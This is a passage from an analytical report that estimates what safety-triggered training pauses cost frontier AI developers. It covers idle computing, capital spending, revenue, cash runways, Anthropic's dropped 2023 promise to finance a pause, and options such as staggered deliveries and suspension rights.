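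The share of capacity stopped affects the estimate most. The other large uncertainty is the share of cost recovered, since the length of a past pause is usually known, at least roughly. A developer that stops more of its capacity also tends to recover less of the cost. The pause costs $615 million if the developer stops 50% of its capacity and recovers nothing, and $11 million if it stops 5% and recovers everything.

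The useful life of the hardware, which investors argue about so much, affects the daily cost much less. So does the cost of capital, even over a wide range. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays 7% on most of its debt, which is backed by contracts with creditworthy customers, but that buyers of its newer unsecured bonds want 15% to 16%. A developer that financed everything at 15% would pay $33 million a day for an idle gigawatt instead of $27 million.

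Idle staff account for 10% of the cost in the base case above. By comparison, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, counting everything from the first experiments to publication. The share is lower here partly because developers now spend far more on machines, and partly because a pause wastes only some of the staff's work, since most of them can find something else useful to do.

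### Why capital spending per day is a different number

The largest technology companies publish what they spend on buildings and equipment, and it comes to very large sums per day. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up this capital spending for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

| Period | Spending by the four | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | About $114 billion | $1.24 billion |
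| July to September 2026 | Over $210 billion | $2.28 billion |
| All of 2026, by the companies' guidance | $720 billion to $740 billion | $1.97 billion to $2.03 billion |
| All of 2027, as Fitzgerald expects | About $1 trillion | $2.7 billion |

Leaving a gigawatt of computing idle for a day costs a little over 1% of the four companies' daily spending in the third quarter of 2026. Idling all of Anthropic's research computing costs about 3.4% of that spending. In 2025, idling a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have cost about 0.35% of the companies' daily spending in the third quarter of that year.

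The $2.28 billion is daily capital spending, which buys assets that last for years. It is not the daily cost of an industry-wide pause, because a pause wastes only the time those assets sit idle. For example, a company that builds a $44 billion gigawatt site in one year spends $120 million a day on it, while leaving the finished site idle costs $27 million a day.

Google's spending turns into a daily cost slowly. In the third quarter it spent $51.4 billion, or $558 million a day. Fitzgerald quotes the company as saying that about 65% of its infrastructure investment went to servers and network equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% to data centres, whose parts last seven to 40 years. If the data centre parts last 20 years on average, the quarter's purchases add about $17.7 million a day to Google's depreciation once they are in service.

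A company's annual depreciation equals its capital spending only if it has spent the same amount every year for as long as its equipment lasts. If equipment lasts five years and spending has grown by 84% a year, as the four companies' spending did in the year to the third quarter of 2026, depreciation is about 42% of the current year's spending. The faster spending grows, the more it overstates the annual cost of the equipment a company already has.

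Much of the money is also unrelated to training. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, which serves all kinds of customers, and the rest included spending on its warehouses and delivery network. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers that paused in 2026, rent most of their machines. Other companies record the spending on those machines, while OpenAI and Anthropic record the rent, so adding the two would count the same machines twice.

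A long pause could reduce capital spending if a company with spare machines postponed its next data centre. That saving would count against the cost of the idle machines, although much of the spending is already committed. At the end of September, Google had promised its suppliers $924 billion in future purchases.

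## Whether developers can afford to honour a pause trigger

On the middle estimates, the machines left idle by each pause of 2026 cost Anthropic or OpenAI no more than about a day's revenue, which either company could easily pay. A year-long pause would be far more dangerous, because both have agreed to buy computing that they can pay for only if their revenue keeps growing quickly.

### The bill against revenue and cash

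Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). About $17.0 billion of that came in the third quarter, or $184 million a day.

The company also has a lot of cash. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion before it sold shares to the public, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts them at $131 billion. Anthropic then received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026). Using Tully's figure, the total is about $240 billion, before subtracting bankers' fees and whatever Anthropic has spent since.

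| Pause at Anthropic | Idle machines | Days of revenue | Share of cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay, middle estimate | $126 million | 0.7 | 0.05% |
| Pretraining delay, high estimate | $1.63 billion | 9 | 0.7% |
| All research computing idle for 42 days | $3.46 billion | 19 | 1.4% |
| All research computing idle for six months | $14.7 billion | 80 | 6% |

Most of this cost is rent that Anthropic would have paid anyway. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, even while it was paying for all its research computing. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period, but most of that was a paper loss on convertible notes, which rose in value along with the company. A short pause would barely change the cash flow because the existing products would stay on sale.

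Tully reports that Anthropic earned about 67 cents of revenue for each dollar of infrastructure cost in the last quarter of 2025, so investors' money would have paid for much of an idle cluster then. Tully puts revenue per dollar at $2.08 for the second quarter of 2026, and the third-quarter figures work out to about $1.72.

OpenAI still seems to be in that position. It expected revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026, or $99 million a day, so the middle estimates for its summer and September pauses equal 0.6 and 1.1 days of revenue. It has not published its cash balance or its burn (the cash it spends beyond what it takes in). The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to burn about $17 billion in 2026, or $47 million a day, and its spending plans have grown since then. A pause wouldn't add much to the burn, which already includes rent on the machines that would sit idle,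 but OpenAI would be spending investors' money on that rent without getting the training.

Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, can pay for AI from advertising and its other businesses. Its operations generated about $42 billion in cash in the third quarter of 2026, or $460 million a day, and an idle gigawatt would cost about 6% of that. But its building programme costs even more than its operations bring in. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that in February Alphabet planned capital spending of up to $185 billion for the year. By the third quarter it was spending at a yearly rate of over $200 billion. If Alphabet paused training, it would still have its advertising income and could slow its building programme.

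### Amodei's warning about buying too much

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic didn't buy more computing if it expected such powerful AI so soon. Amodei answered that a developer has to reserve a data centre one or two years before it knows what its revenue will be. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $1 trillion in 2027, and Anthropic could in theory commit to spending $1 trillion a year on computing. But if revenue then came in at $800 billion, Amodei said, there was "no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". He therefore bought less, accepting that Anthropic might have to turn some customers away.

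A pause could cause the same shortfall if it delayed the growth in revenue. The delay that puts revenue a given amount below plan is:

**delay in days = 365 × ln(planned revenue ÷ actual revenue) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)**

Amodei's example is a 20% revenue shortfall. If revenue is growing tenfold a year, a 35-day delay puts it 20% below plan. The same shortfall takes a 55-day delay at the pace of Anthropic's third quarter, when revenue rose 45% in three months, and a 118-day delay if revenue doubles each year.

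Amodei was describing a company that had bet everything on its forecast, which Anthropic has avoided doing. A six-week training pause also need not delay revenue by six weeks, since the developer continues its research and still sells its existing models. But the faster a developer expects to grow, the shorter the revenue delay it can afford.

Amodei also gave Patel a simplified example of a healthy developer. It spends $100 billion a year on computing, half for training and half for serving customers. Those customers bring in $150 billion, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion. If it stopped training for a year and kept its customers, it would still make $50 billion, and its revenue would have to fall by a third before it lost money. But if it had already agreed to double its computing the following year, it would lose $50 billion even if no customer left, because it would owe $200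 billion for computing and its revenue would still be $150 billion.

### How long a pause the money would cover

Anthropic is closer to the second case. It owes $70.7 billion for computing and infrastructure in the year from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It owes an average of about $320 million a day from then until the end of 2030. The table shows estimates of how long its $240 billion would last if it stopped developing new models altogether, assuming that it pays everything it has committed to, buys no other computing, raises no more money and keeps its other running costs at about $57 million a day. That daily figure is implied by its third-quarter revenue, computing expense and adjusted operating margin of 11%.

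| Revenue after the pause begins | Shortfall in first year | Yearly shortfall after that | Cash lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $184 million a day | $24 billion | $71 billion | About 4 years |
| Halves over the first year, then holds | $41 billion | $104 billion | 2.9 years |
| Stops at once | $92 billion | $138 billion | 2.1 years |

Anthropic could make the money last longer by ending the contracts it is allowed to leave. However, Kahn points out that customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can.

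Lenders and investors would react long before the cash ran out. Loans often require the borrower to keep a minimum amount of cash or limit its debt relative to its earnings, and lenders typically check this every quarter. A two-week pause probably wouldn't break these conditions, but a year of falling revenue might. Published reports on Anthropic's debt don't mention a safety pause as a breach. If a pause did lead to a breach under its agreement with Broadcom, the higher interest rate could cost up to $1.7 billion a year on the full $42 billion of notes, which is more than the high estimate for idle machines during the pretraining delay.

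The timing of a pause may matter as much as its length. Anthropic already had the money from its share sale when it disclosed its pretraining delay, ten days after the sale closed. OpenAI has confidentially filed to go public and will probably do so in 2027, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also cut the valuation it is seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion. A pause of a few weeks just before OpenAI sells shares could therefore hurt it more than a longer pause afterwards.

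A pause of under three months seems unlikely to threaten Anthropic's finances, but one of six months to a year could make new funding expensive. OpenAI can probably sustain only a shorter pause, though nobody can say how much shorter without seeing its accounts.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

METR, a safety research organization that helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, asks in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) whether a developer is prepared to pause if dangerous capabilities exceed what its protections can handle. In the first version of its own policy that September, Anthropic (2023) promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". The promise also covered a long delay between training a model and releasing it. During a pause, Anthropic would work on the missing safeguards while its partners kept access to existing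 models, which would continue to bring in some revenue.

Anthropic did not specify how large a reserve should be or how long a pause the company had to be able to withstand. A responsible scaling officer would report to the board each quarter on how well the company was carrying out the policy. But Anthropic didn't promise to publish those reports, so outsiders could not have checked whether it was preparing financially for a pause.

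The promise seems to have disappeared from later versions. The summary of governance measures in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) includes a responsible scaling officer, anonymous reporting and procedures for incidents, but nothing about finances. Neither *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) nor *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a section on planning or paying for a pause. The original promise was only one item in a list, so these omissions strongly suggest, but don't prove, that Anthropic dropped it.

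GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't honour. That is a reasonable defence of withdrawing the unconditional pledge to pause, but a weaker one of dropping the financial promise, because Anthropic could have kept enough money for a pause whatever its rivals did, and would need that money in a coordinated pause too.

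### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns investors that safety could delay its products. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, says the company assesses how useful each model would be to cyberattackers before release, and may then delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic says commercial goals and competitive pressure influence its safety decisions.

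Anthropic also warns about the cost of too little caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as saying that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An uninsured loss on that scale would far exceed the cost of leaving machines idle during a pause.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, and concludes that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally postponed its next pretraining run, though only for weeks.

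Outside shareholders would find it hard to stop a pause. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance their financial interests against the public benefit named in its charter. An independent trust can generally choose most of the directors, and the founders' company controls 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Shareholders can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly" (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

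### Ways to make a pause cheaper

Sharma wants boards to "fund the pause" by having the finance chief model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. Anthropic could afford such a delay. Even with no revenue, its committed computing and other costs would total $23 billion over 90 days, less than a tenth of its cash. Research computing alone would cost $7.0 billion. If investors want an 8% return and the reserve earns 4%, holding $7.0 billion costs $280 million a year. However, Anthropic will need its cash for computing over the next few years, and it hasn't said that it has set any aside for a pause.

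**Rights to suspend or sublet capacity.** Anthropic can leave its SpaceXAI contracts on 90 days' notice, and Mithril sells reservations that customers can interrupt. Neither company designed these terms for safety pauses, and no developer has disclosed a contract that suspends rent during one. Such flexibility can be expensive. In November, renting B300 chips on demand cost 86% more than reserving them. If Anthropic moved a tenth of its $78 million a day of research computing to on-demand terms at that markup, it would pay an extra $2.4 billion a year. Handing those machines back for 42 days would save only about $600 million. A developer that already rents short-term because it needs chips quickly gets the flexibility at no extra cost. A right to sublet should cost less, but would help only in a pause long enough to find tenants.

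Staggering deliveries can limit how much capacity a pause leaves idle. Anthropic has agreed to take more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, though it hasn't described the schedule as preparation for a pause. Suppose a developer takes a gigawatt in four equal blocks, one each quarter, instead of all at once. If it pauses after the second block arrives, it has at most half a gigawatt to find other uses for, and it may be able to postpone the other half. If it doesn't pause, it has 37.5% less capacity over the first year and pays that much less rent, but it misses the training and sales the extra capacity would have allowed. The supplier may also charge for the right to postpone.

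A developer that can shift machines from training to serving customers when demand rises could do the same in a pause. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 showed that a training site can also be useful for serving customers. Amodei told Patel that a developer first decides how much computing to buy, and customer demand then determines how much is left for training. Most training hardware can already serve customers, so the main cost in normal times is keeping the serving software working on each type of chip. Fifty engineers at Anthropic's average pay would cost $175,000 a day. New safeguards may make switching harder, though, because engineers can't quickly open an offline or highly restricted cluster to customers without undoing some of its protection.

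OpenAI and Anthropic both planned safety work for their pauses, but neither has said whether it had a list of work ready to run in advance. A team of 20 keeping such a list up to date would cost about $26 million a year at Anthropic's average pay. If the list let OpenAI use another 10% of the capacity stopped in a pause like its summer one, OpenAI would recover about $11 million. Two or three such pauses a year would cover the team's cost, not counting the value of better safety tests.

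### Whether the bill explains the reluctance to pause

There is a serious case that money is an obstacle to honouring a pause trigger. Stopping all of Anthropic's research computing would idle $78 million of capacity a day, while its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $20 million a day. About 70% of its main infrastructure contracts by value are non-cancellable, according to Tully, and the payments will keep rising. The pauses of 2026 may look affordable because the companies kept them short and partial, as we would expect if a full stop would have been too expensive.

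Developers blame competition for their reluctance to pause. When Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in remarks quoted by PC Gamer. OpenAI's leaders also complained of a competitive disadvantage. Both companies have called for the industry to slow down together, and neither has publicly asked its suppliers for rent relief during a pause. Companies have reason to prefer this explanation, since admitting that they bought too much computing capacity would reflect worse on them.

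Google DeepMind's policy restricts training the least of the three, even though Google has a large income from outside AI. If the cost of idle machines were the main deterrent, one might expect Google to make the firmest promise to pause. This is only one company, and it may have other reasons for its policy, but it suggests that having the money doesn't by itself make a developer willing to stop.

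Competition explains a developer's refusal to pause for up to about three months better than cost does. For pauses of a year or more, the two are hard to separate, because a developer that loses customers to its rivals also loses the revenue it needs to pay for its computing. A coordinated pause would help to distinguish them, because developers would no longer fear falling behind one another but would still have to pay for their idle machines. If they still refused to stop, the cost of those machines would be a more likely reason.
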